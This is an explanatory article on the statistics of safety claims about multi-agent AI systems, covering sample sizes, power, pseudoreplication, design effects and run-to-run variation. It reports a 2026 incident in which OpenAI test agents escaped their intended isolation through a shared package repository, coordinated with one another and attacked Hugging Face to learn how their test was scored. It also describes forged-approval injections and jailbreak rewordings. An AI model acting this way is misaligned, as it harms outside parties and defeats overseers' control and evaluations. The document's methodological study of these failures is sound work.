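# Sample sizes and minimum evidence for safety claims about multi-agent AI systems

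## What a safety claim asserts and what it takes to support it

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions or messages affect one another. Most of these agents combine a large language model, which generates text, with software for using tools and keeping a memory of earlier steps. Organisations have begun to use such systems for work that crosses departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that must coordinate with IT agents over a new employee's access and with finance agents over payroll.

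Developers and researchers check the safety of multi-agent AI systems by running them in chosen situations and counting the failures. A safety claim is a statement about a system's behaviour that rests on these counts. The evidence a claim needs depends on its wording, and can range from a single run to thousands of runs or a broad sample of situations.

### An example: four purchasing agents

A hypothetical company uses four AI agents to handle its purchasing. One looks for sellers, one negotiates, one watches the budget and one signs contracts. The company tests them on an order for 500 office chairs with a $40,000 spending limit. A separate language model simulates three outside sellers. An unsafe deal is any contract that exceeds the limit or is with a seller that fails the company's fraud check. The agents sign no unsafe deals in 20 runs, and the company wants to conclude that the system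 is safe to use.

A run is one complete execution of the whole system, from a fresh start to a scored outcome. Here, it begins with the order and ends with a signed or abandoned deal, which the tester marks as safe or unsafe. Testing the four agents separately would not replace testing them together because, as Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Each run counts as one observation, not four, because each agent's messages influence the others.

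Language models generate text partly at random, so the same order can end differently on a second attempt. A seed is the number that fixes one draw of this randomness. The company's 20 seeds are 20 repeated runs of agents that were already trained, but in studies that train their own agents, "20 seeds" can mean 20 separate trainings. A scenario is the task, environment, rules and starting conditions of a test. The company used only one scenario, the chair order. The simulated sellers are co-players, which are agents that the system meets but that the company is not assessing.

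The failure rate is the share of runs in which the defined unsafe outcome occurs. The observed rate is 0 in 20. The target population is all the scenarios, co-players and conditions that the claim covers, which for this company includes thousands of future orders and all kinds of sellers. The test covered a very small part of that population. Even within that part, the true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%, the one-sided 95% upper limit that *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) derives for 0 events among 20 tested components.

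### Five kinds of claim

The company could make at least five different claims about its agents.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The agents can sign an unsafe deal. |
| Rate | The agents sign an unsafe deal in about 8% of runs. |
| Comparison | The new version signs fewer unsafe deals than the old one. |
| Limit | The agents sign an unsafe deal in fewer than 1% of runs. |
| Generalisation | The result also holds for other orders and other sellers. |

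One failing run is enough to support an existence claim if someone else can reproduce it from the recorded scenario, software versions and seed. Reproduction matters because an apparent failure may be a scoring error. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the strength of this evidence for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to provoke failures. If the procedure yields a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 20 when ε is 5%. When the failure is rare, a clean test barely changes those odds, because the test would probably find no failure even if the system were capable of it.

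The same reproducible run settles none of the other four claims. It doesn't provide a usable failure rate. Even if the company had picked one run at random and it failed, the result would be consistent with any true rate from 2.5% to 100% at 95% confidence. In practice, testers usually find failures by searching, often without recording how many attempts came before. The run also doesn't support a comparison with the old version, which may fail in the same way more often. It disproves the claim that failures never happen, but doesn't show whether the failure rate is within a 1% limit. And because it comes from one scenario with one set of sellers, it doesn't show what happens with others. In the risk management terms that Reid and colleagues adopt, a reproducible failure belongs to risk identification ("What could happen?"), while likelihood belongs to the next step, risk analysis.

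### Rates: standard error and confidence interval

The remaining claims concern quantities that nobody observes directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, a distinction that also applies to the purchasing agents. "The agents failed in 8 of 100 runs" is descriptive and needs no statistics. "The agents fail in about 8% of such runs" is inferential, because it generalises from the observed runs to a larger population. "The agents are safer than the old version" is evaluative, because it adds the judgement that this failure rate is a fair measure of safety.

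In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating a test's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. In the chair order example, the population is all the runs the system could produce with those sellers, and the observed rate estimates the rate in that population.

Suppose the company now makes 100 independent runs and counts 8 unsafe deals. If it repeated the whole exercise, it might count 5 the next time and 11 the time after, with no change in the agents. The standard error measures the typical size of this fluctuation. For a yes-or-no outcome with observed rate p in n independent runs it is

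√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. Because n stands under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 2.7% to 13.3%. The 95% is the approximate share of intervals that would contain the true rate if the company repeated the 100-run test many times and computed an interval each time. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate, although many readers take it that way.

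The usual formula is unreliable in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 observations. When a test has no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval for 0 in 20 runs is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true failure rate is certain to be zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that keeps a sensible width near 0% and 100%. For 8 failures in 100 runs, the Wilson interval is 4.1% to 15.0%. Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with a large number of questions, but tests of multi-agent systems, where every run is expensive, are more often small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' warning to apply.

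A claim about a failure rate needs a definition of failure, a count of independent runs and an interval. If the agents fail on the chair order in 8 of 100 runs, the company can say that the failure rate is between 1 in 25 and 1 in 7.

### Comparisons: statistical power

Suppose the company's engineers produce a new version that halves the true failure rate, from 8% to 4%. If the company runs each version 100 times, will the test reveal the improvement?

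Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Combining the standard errors of the two versions' failure rates gives the observed gap a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100), or about 3.3 percentage points. The true gap of 4 points is barely larger than that. At the usual 5% significance level, power is about 22%, so the test would miss a halving of the failure rate from 8% to 4% nearly four times out of five. To reach the standard target of 80% power, the company would need about 550 runs of each version.

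The same calculation can start from a fixed sample size and give the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. With 100 runs per version and a starting rate of 8%, the company can reliably detect an improvement only if it removes nearly all the failures. Some agent-safety papers report their minimum detectable effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which studies whether language-model agents that produce safe text also use tools safely, reports 10 to 13 percentage points with about 252 observations per model and condition. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the repeated runs of each configuration were correlated and the significance test did not account for this.

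*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the "marginal safety claim", that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor, as an option for developers who cannot quantify absolute safety. A finding of "no significant difference" does not support this claim when statistical power is low. If the new version doubled the failure rate from 4% to 8%, a comparison of 100 runs of each version would miss the increase nearly four times out of five.

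Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, because some scenarios are hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in the question scores of leading models, high enough to make the reduction worthwhile. Even with this pairing, Miller's worked example needs about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power. Many published rankings are based on too little data. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

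Even a statistically significant difference between two rates does not establish that the new version is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rates must measure the same thing. Their example of the error is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. The company would make the same mistake if it counted every unsafe offer made by the old version but only the unsafe contracts signed by the new one. A larger sample would not correct this. Calling the new version safer also requires a judgment that the measured difference makes it better. A version that walks away from every negotiation would never sign an unsafe deal, but few buyers would consider it an improvement.

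### Limits and generalisation

A limit claim depends only on the upper end of the confidence interval. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for judging evidence about AI systems, requires the tester to fix the maximum tolerable rate before the test and accepts the claim only if the upper confidence bound is at or below that rate. If the limit is 10% and the test finds 8 failures in 100, the observed rate is under the limit, but the upper bound is about 15%. The claim therefore remains "unresolved", which *R-BED* distinguishes from "safe".

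A test can be large enough to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit but far too small to show which of two systems fails less often. Kaur calculates that if a system must complete 299 trials without a failure to pass, a system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. Detecting a reduction in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 trials of each system.

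A generalisation claim covers a wider population than the cases tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals because they must allow for the choice of questions, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The company's 100 runs estimate the failure rate for one chair order and one set of simulated sellers. A claim about orders in general needs a sample of orders, and the same applies to sellers. Each order or seller the company adds counts as one observation of how much orders or sellers differ, however many runs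 it makes with each.

### Statistical sufficiency

Statistical sufficiency means having enough independent evidence to support a stated claim at a stated confidence. It depends on the claim as well as the evidence, so the number of runs alone does not determine it. The 8 failures in 100 runs are enough to claim, at 95% confidence, that the agents fail on the chair order in more than 2% of runs, but not that they fail in less than 10%. They provide no evidence about an order for laptops.

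The term resembles an older one with a different meaning. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, made sufficiency a criterion for summaries of data. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. For independent runs with the same failure rate, the total number of failures is sufficient, so once the company knows that 8 of 100 runs failed, learning which 8 adds nothing about the rate. The total is equally sufficient when there are 0 failures in 20 runs, or in 2, because Fisher's criterion doesn't address whether the data contained enough information to begin with.

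Kaur sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from behaviour in a test. The first is "statistical sufficiency", used in the newer sense of a sample large enough to distinguish a safety-relevant signal from sampling noise. The second, distributional validity, requires the test inputs to represent the inputs in deployment. The third, structural generalization, requires robustness to extend beyond the particular test items, so that passing is evidence of a lasting property rather than of having learned to pass the test.

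A very large test can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the company repeats the chair order 3,000 times with the same simulated sellers and sees no unsafe deal. By the arithmetic in *R-BED*, 2,995 clean trials support a limit of 0.1%, so the evidence is sufficient for this order and these sellers. But the simulated sellers all bargain honestly. If one in five real sellers sends a forged message saying that the budget agent has already approved the price, and the purchasing agents believe half of these messages, the failure rate in use is at least 10%, a hundred times the limit. Another 27,000 clean runs with the simulated sellers would lower the supported limit to 0.01%, but the failure rate in use would still be at least 10%.

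Kaur gives a short proof of the general point. If the harmful inputs lie in a region that the test almost never samples but deployment almost always does, a system can pass the test cleanly and still have almost any failure rate in deployment. The test result supports a claim about deployment only with an assumption that links the two sets of inputs. To check this assumption, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this finding is limited because the queries came from ordinary users. The test prompts might be much more similar to what real attackers send.

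The third condition can fail even after the company repairs its test. Suppose the company adds the forged approval to one run in five, always in the same words, and the agents reject it every time. They may have learned to reject only that wording and still accept the same forgery in Spanish or as a meeting note. Kaur cites published attacks in which a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request but complies when it is put in the past tense, in another language, in code or as role-play. The second and third conditions partly overlap, since a random sample of real sellers' messages would also contain some rewordings. They differ when sellers adapt, because a dishonest seller who sees one message fail will write another that no earlier sample contains. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to report, alongside the main score, how consistent the system is across rewordings with the same meaning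 and how much more often attacks succeed when they come from families outside the test.

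## Why agents in the same run are not separate observations

The calculations so far count each run of the purchasing agents as one observation, although a run contains four agents and many messages. Counting agents would turn 20 runs into 80 observations. If each run contained 50 messages, counting messages would turn them into 1,000, and every confidence interval would shrink. The argument against doing this has three premises:

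1. Agents in the same run influence one another.
2. Outcomes that influence one another are not independent.
3. The usual formulas for standard errors and confidence intervals assume independent observations.

A standard error that treats agents, messages or rounds in the same run as separate observations is unreliable. It is too small, and so overstates the evidence, when outcomes within a run resemble one another, as they often do. For example, agents that read the same forged approval, and then read each other's replies to it, tend to accept or reject it together. When agents compete, outcomes within a run can differ more than they would by chance. If only $5,000 remains in the budget and one agent spends it, the others can't. Counting agents would then understate the evidence.

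An independent unit is the smallest part of an experiment whose outcome the other parts do not influence. In most tests of multi-agent systems, this unit is the run, because each run starts fresh.

### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, introduced the term pseudoreplication for a statistical test that treats dependent observations, or repeated measurements of one unit, as independent repeats of the experiment. In one of his examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves decay faster at a depth of 1 metre in a lake than at 10 metres by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference would show that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The eight bags at each spot therefore count as only one independent observation of that depth. Hurlbert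 examined 176 ecological experiments published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

Computing researchers also mistake repeated measurements from one run for independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a student who simulates a network once, records the delays of a million data packets and reports a sample size of one million. The student has one experimental unit, observed a million times, and the resulting confidence interval can be more than ten times too narrow. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number, such as its average delay, and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

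*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) follows this approach for a simulated technology forum whose users are language-model agents. The study runs a 30-day simulation 30 times with different seeds and calculates its main confidence intervals across the 30 runs, regardless of how many posts each run contains. It calls earlier studies' reliance on single runs a critical limitation.

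Whether a count is pseudoreplication depends on the claim it is used to support. Hurlbert's eight bags are valid observations of the spot where they lie. Similarly, the messages in one run are evidence of how a forged approval spread in that run, but not of how often such forgeries spread.

When agents interact in a run, one agent's output becomes part of another's input, so there is reason to expect observations of them to be dependent. Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Observations made close together are not necessarily dependent, but the case for dependence here rests on the agents' interaction rather than their closeness. How strong the dependence is is an empirical question.

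### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose the company expands its team to eight agents and tests whether each agent believes the forged approval. In five runs, the numbers of agents that believe it are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, or 20 of 40. If the 40 agents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 35% to 65%. But independent agents would rarely produce such uneven runs. If each agent had a 50% chance of believing the approval, fewer than one in a thousand five-run tests would include two or more runs in which either all eight agents believed it or none did.

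The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much outcomes in the same run resemble one another. When it is positive, it is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between runs. At ρ = 0, two agents from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, and at ρ = 1, all agents in a run have the same outcome. In this example, ρ is about 0.5.

The effect on the standard error follows from the variance of an average. If each of m agents has an outcome with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the sum of their outcomes contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

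(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance for independent agents. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups reduces the effective number of observations. For groups of eight agents and ρ = 0.5, it is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 40 agents provide about as much information as 40/4.5 ≈ 9 independent observations.

| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | Design effect | What 40 agents in 5 runs are worth |
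|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 observations |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 24 observations |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 observations |
| 1 | 8.0 | 5 observations |

This correction widens the interval from 35–65% to 17–83%. That is still too narrow, because the estimate of ρ comes from only five runs. Calculating the interval directly from the five run-level shares, using the t-distribution to allow for the small sample, gives about 1% to 99%, so the company has learned almost nothing about how often its agents believe the forgery.

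Adding agents to each run raises the effective number of observations only up to a limit, which is the number of runs divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.5, five runs can never be worth more than 10 independent observations, even with a thousand agents in each. Counting messages as observations is even riskier, because each run contains so many. If each of five runs has 240 messages and ρ is only 0.05, the 1,200 messages are worth about 93 independent observations.

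A tester who doesn't know ρ can safely analyse run averages. If the agents turn out to be independent, their averages vary less from run to run, so the analysis keeps most of the information. With five runs of eight agents, the small sample requires a larger multiplier, which typically makes the interval about 37% wider than one based on 40 independent agents. If ρ is 0.5, treating the 40 agents as separate observations produces an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

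### An experiment with copies of one model

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether interaction changes agents that start as copies of one model. Each run used eight copies of the language model Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and settings. In the Greenfield scenario, the copies acted as committee members dividing $10 million among community services. In the Riverton scenario, they divided $5 million among measures to help a company and its workers adopt AI.

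In the main condition, four copies received a private brief with one set of priorities and four received a brief with another. They then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with copies that had the same brief. Before and after, every copy answered the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budgets. For each copy, Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in its five personality scores, which range from 1 to 5. They then averaged these totals over the eight copies to get one measure of drift per run.

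Control conditions removed the conversations, the briefs or both. In a solo condition, each copy kept its brief and generated text alone for 30 rounds, with as many model calls as in the conversations.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversations | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and solo generation | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
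| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Two other conditions, with five and seven runs per scenario, tested conversations without briefs and open conversations in which all copies had the same brief.

With the briefs held fixed, conversations raised the drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per personality score. The difference remained when Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, set to zero. The effect varied widely among other models. In tests with eight runs against five, conversations raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's drift by 1.6 and 1.3 points, but raised GPT-4.1-mini's by only 0.11 and 0.003, neither of which was statistically significant.

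Solo generation produced about three-quarters of the increase in drift, and the difference between solo generation and conversation was not statistically significant in either scenario. Much of the drift may therefore come from producing and rereading a long history of text rather than from social influence. Copies with neither briefs nor conversations also drifted more than copies with only briefs, so part of the 0.9 gap reflects unusually stable answers in the briefs-only comparison group.

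A personality questionnaire also doesn't measure a safety outcome. A change in an agent's extraversion score doesn't show that the agent is more likely to sign an unsafe contract. Zheng and colleagues measured the drift immediately after the interaction, and they leave open whether it lasts or affects behaviour.

The main result also does not show that interaction destroys independence. If conversations moved every copy by exactly the same amount, average drift would rise, but knowing one copy's outcome would reveal nothing new about another's. The intraclass correlation measures dependence directly, and it was small in this experiment. For the interacting copies it was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton, giving design effects of 1.0 and 1.24. The largest value, 0.129 (design effect 1.9), came from Greenfield copies that had briefs but never interacted.

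These estimates are too imprecise to show that interacting agents are nearly independent. By the standard formula, an estimate of 0.034 from eight runs of eight agents is compatible with a true value of about 0.36, which would mean a design effect of 3.5. The correlation may also differ for other outcomes. For example, agents that barely influence each other's personality scores may still copy each other's decisions about a forged approval. Although the experiment did not find strong correlation, it supports treating the run as the unit of analysis, mainly because it shows that a long interaction can change agents in ways that their starting conditions don't predict.

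### Permutation tests with few runs

Zheng and colleagues analysed their data both by agent and by run. To estimate the total effect in Riverton, they compared eight runs that had both briefs and conversations to three that had neither. The estimated difference was 0.65 in both analyses. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had no effect, was 0.002 when they counted agents and 0.0545 when they counted runs. The result is significant at the usual 5% threshold only in the analysis by agent.

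The run-level analysis used an exact permutation test. If the conditions have no effect, the labels on the 11 runs are interchangeable. There are 165 ways to choose which three runs are labeled "neither", and the test calculates the difference between the groups for each of them. The p-value is the share of these assignments that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Nine of the 165 did, giving a p-value of 0.0545. Even if the groups had been perfectly separated, the p-value could not have been lower than 1/165, or 0.006, so this test could not have produced the agent-level value of 0.002. The change of test may explain part of the gap between the two p-values, since the agent-level analysis used Welch's t-test, which compares averages without assuming equal variances.

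The main comparison, between runs with conversations and runs with briefs only, was significant in both analyses. In Greenfield, all eight runs with conversations had more drift than any of the five without. Only one of the 1,287 possible assignments gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.0008. In Riverton, the p-value was 0.0039.

With very few runs, a permutation test can't produce a small p-value, whatever the data. There are only 20 ways to assign six runs to two groups of three. The difference between the groups is largest when one has the three highest values, and swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. A two-sided test counts both, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

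| Runs in each group | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Zheng and colleagues switched off the agents' structured memory and compared three runs with conversations and briefs against three with neither. In Greenfield, drift was 2.00, 2.25 and 3.19 in the first group and 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69 in the second. The groups do not overlap, but the exact p-value is 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per group. Treating the 48 agents as separate observations gives 0.00000006. Welch's t-test on the six run averages gives about 0.04, but it assumes roughly normal variation between runs, and three values per group are too few to check that.

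Comparing four runs with four others can give a two-sided p-value of 0.029, but only if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. Four per group is therefore the smallest equal group size that can produce a significant two-sided result, but it does not give a good chance of detecting a real difference.

### Agents that never interact

Suppose the company sends the forged approval to eight agents separately and gives them no way to communicate. The first premise fails, so the test provides eight observations of how a single agent responds, but none of how a team responds, because no agent can warn or mislead another.

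Sometimes separate groups share a run. In Zheng and colleagues' main condition, four copies had one brief, four had another, and the two groups exchanged no messages. Each group could count separately under the definition of an independent unit, but each run supplied only one group per brief. Analysing each run as one unit is the cautious choice.

Even agents that are isolated from each other can add no information. When Zheng and colleagues asked for budget allocations at temperature zero, all three runs with neither briefs nor conversations gave identical answers. A thousand more runs under the same conditions would probably have given the same answers.

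### Runs that share a server or memory

Starting runs separately doesn't guarantee that they are independent. If ten runs use the same server and it slows down, agents in all ten may time out and abandon their deals. A tester who runs the old version in the morning and the new version in the afternoon could mistake a busy server for a change in safety. Krishnamachari recommends running both versions under the same conditions, in random order, and comparing them within each batch. This cancels the effect of disturbances that affect both versions equally, but a claim about performance across different servers or days still requires tests on several servers or days.

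Shared memory connects runs more directly. Suppose an agent in the third run saves a note that a seller is trustworthy, and agents in the next 17 runs read it. If the note is false, one error can cause 17 unsafe deals. Randomising the order of the runs doesn't remove this influence. The company must either clear the memory before each run or treat the whole sequence as one observation. The same applies to shared files, caches and accounts whenever one run can change something that another can read.

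### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a connection of this kind. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a specified weakness. The agents installed software from a shared package repository, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task created a folder in the repository whose name was a request for help. Other agents found it and replied by creating more folders. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and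 files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test scored their work.

Of the 1,200 agents, 58% joined the attack. Treating them as independent observations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 61%, but this interval has no useful meaning because the agents' decisions depended on each other's discoveries and requests. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. If that method had failed, hundreds of agents might never have joined. METR also found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

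Using all the agents that OpenAI launched as the denominator would give a much lower percentage but would not make the agents independent. The 1,200 are also a selected group, since they are the agents that took part in the message board. The incident counts as one event for a claim about how often a large launch of such agents leads to an attack on another company. It supports the claim that these agents can coordinate an attack, but not an estimate of the rate of such attacks, especially since METR investigated this launch because an attack had occurred. METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

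The number of observations can differ between outcomes of the same incident. Agents had already used the repository to exchange messages in June. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which by its account erased the old messages, and agents began communicating through the new copy within about a day of the first recorded launches. Agents therefore set up a message board at least twice, but there was only one attack on Hugging Face. The two message boards may not be independent observations, because the agents may have learned the habit during earlier training.

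## How many repeated runs are needed

When the run is the unit of analysis, the number of runs needed depends on which kinds of randomness the claim covers, how often the failure occurs and how small a difference the claim is about.

### What a seed can refer to

A study that reports "five seeds" may have repeated any of several things, because at least five parts of a test can vary between runs.

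| Source of randomness | What can change | What a tester repeats to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The numerical weights that the model learns | The whole training |
| Model sampling | The agents' words and actions | Runs of the same trained system |
| Environment | Delays, tool errors, search results | Runs under fresh conditions |
| Simulated users and co-players | What they write, and when | Runs with newly generated replies |
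| Automated judge | The score for a given transcript | The scoring of one saved transcript |

Each new run of the purchasing agents varies every source of randomness in this table except training. The spread between runs therefore combines four sources, and the tester can separate them only by holding some fixed. For example, scoring one saved transcript ten times measures only the variation in the judge's scoring.

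Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, measured judge variation and run-to-run variation separately in a test where agents use images and software tools to help a simulated user. Repeating the judge on fixed transcripts and repeating the full runs both gave standard deviations below 1.3 percentage points. But when they replaced the judge with a different language model, one agent's success rate rose from 34.9% to 47.3% on the same transcripts. On 100 transcripts that human experts also scored, the default judge passed 34% and the human majority passed 44%. More runs would not remove this kind of error, because repeating a judge measures its consistency, not its accuracy.

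Ma and colleagues also used a language model to check the simulated users. The model flagged user misbehavior in 30 to 72 of the 258 scenarios, depending on the agent under test. Excluding these scenarios raised most agents' success rates, by up to 4.6 points. However, the check caught only four of the ten simulated users that a human expert marked as failing.

Testers can also remove a source of randomness by resetting the environment before each task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 23 business applications, restores every application to a saved state. This stops one run from influencing the next, but the results cover only that starting state.

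### One trained system or a training method

Suppose the company trains its own negotiating agent once and then runs the team five times on the chair order. The five runs show how this one trained agent behaves, but not how an agent retrained with a new seed would behave. Counting them as five observations of the training process would be the same mistake as counting Hurlbert's eight bags of leaves at one spot as eight observations of a depth.

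If the company trains the agent S times and makes R runs with each result, the variance of the average failure rate is

σ_T²/S + σ_R²/(S × R)

where σ_T² is the variance between trainings and σ_R² is the variance between runs of the same trained agent. Extra runs per training shrink only the second term. Suppose the average failure rate is 8% and the rates of separately trained agents have a standard deviation of 5 points. One training with 320 runs estimates the method's average failure rate with a standard error of 5.2 points, and 32,000 runs would reduce this only to 5.0. Ten trainings with 32 runs each also make 320 runs, but bring the standard error down to 2.2 points.

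If the company trains the agent only once, it can't estimate σ_T. A standard error calculated from the 320 runs alone would be 1.5 points, less than a third of the correct value for a claim about the method. That calculation would be correct for a claim about this particular agent, or about a finished model that a company buys, until the supplier replaces the model.

### Training runs in cooperative reinforcement learning

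Researchers met this problem earlier in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. There was no clear standard for the number of training runs, and most papers used few because training was expensive. Many did not state how many evaluation runs they used. Papers also reported very different results for the same algorithm on the same StarCraft map, even with the same game version and training length.

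Gorsane and colleagues proposed a default of ten independent training runs per algorithm. They evaluated each run at regular intervals with 32 episodes (single plays of the game) and used 320 episodes for the final score. Each run contributes one average score per task, so the 3,200 final episodes count as only ten independent observations of the training method on that task.

Gorsane and colleagues took the number of training runs, ten, from Agarwal and colleagues' work on single agents, which found that the usual handful of runs did not account for the variability of the results. Because many research groups cannot afford more runs, they also recommended pooling results across tasks and estimating the uncertainty with the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the existing data.

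This protocol compares typical performance, but a safety claim may depend on the worst training runs. If one run in ten produces agents that cheat their partners, a set of ten runs will include no such case 35% of the time. Even when a set includes one, the protocol's main summary, the interquartile mean, may leave it out, because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores to limit the influence of outliers.

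### Variation between runs of the same system

Even a system with fixed weights gives different results from one test to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in real software. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

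Most papers report the score from one pass through the tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with one scaffold. A developer whose agent went from 29% to 32% after a change could easily credit the change for a difference that came from chance.

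Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. The model should then always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but rounding differences that depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests can change the choice. Standard deviations at temperature zero were 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than at the normal settings. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run, searched a single file and failed. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

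Agents can still produce identical outputs at temperature zero, as Zheng and colleagues found with their budget allocations, but in a long task small differences have more chances to affect the result. Agents tested at temperature zero can also perform differently when a company uses them at a higher temperature. DeepSWE-preview's average success rate was 31.4% at its normal setting and 20.4% at zero.

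Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 "runs" of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36, assuming their median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each of their "runs" is a full pass through 500 tasks, so nine passes are 4,500 runs in the sense used here. With only 20 similar scenarios, the standard deviation of a pass would be about 7.5 points, and detecting the same 2-point improvement would take about 220 passes, or 4,400 runs.

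All these data come from single agents. In a multi-agent system, a changed word in one agent's message enters the other agents' inputs, so small differences may spread further. But agents that check one another's work might correct these differences. The single-agent figures are only a rough guide, so the purchasing company would need to measure the variation between runs of its own multi-agent system.

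### pass@k and pass^k

Averages over repeated runs don't show how often a system succeeds every time. Researchers use two measures for this. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If c of m runs of a scenario succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester averages these values over the scenarios.

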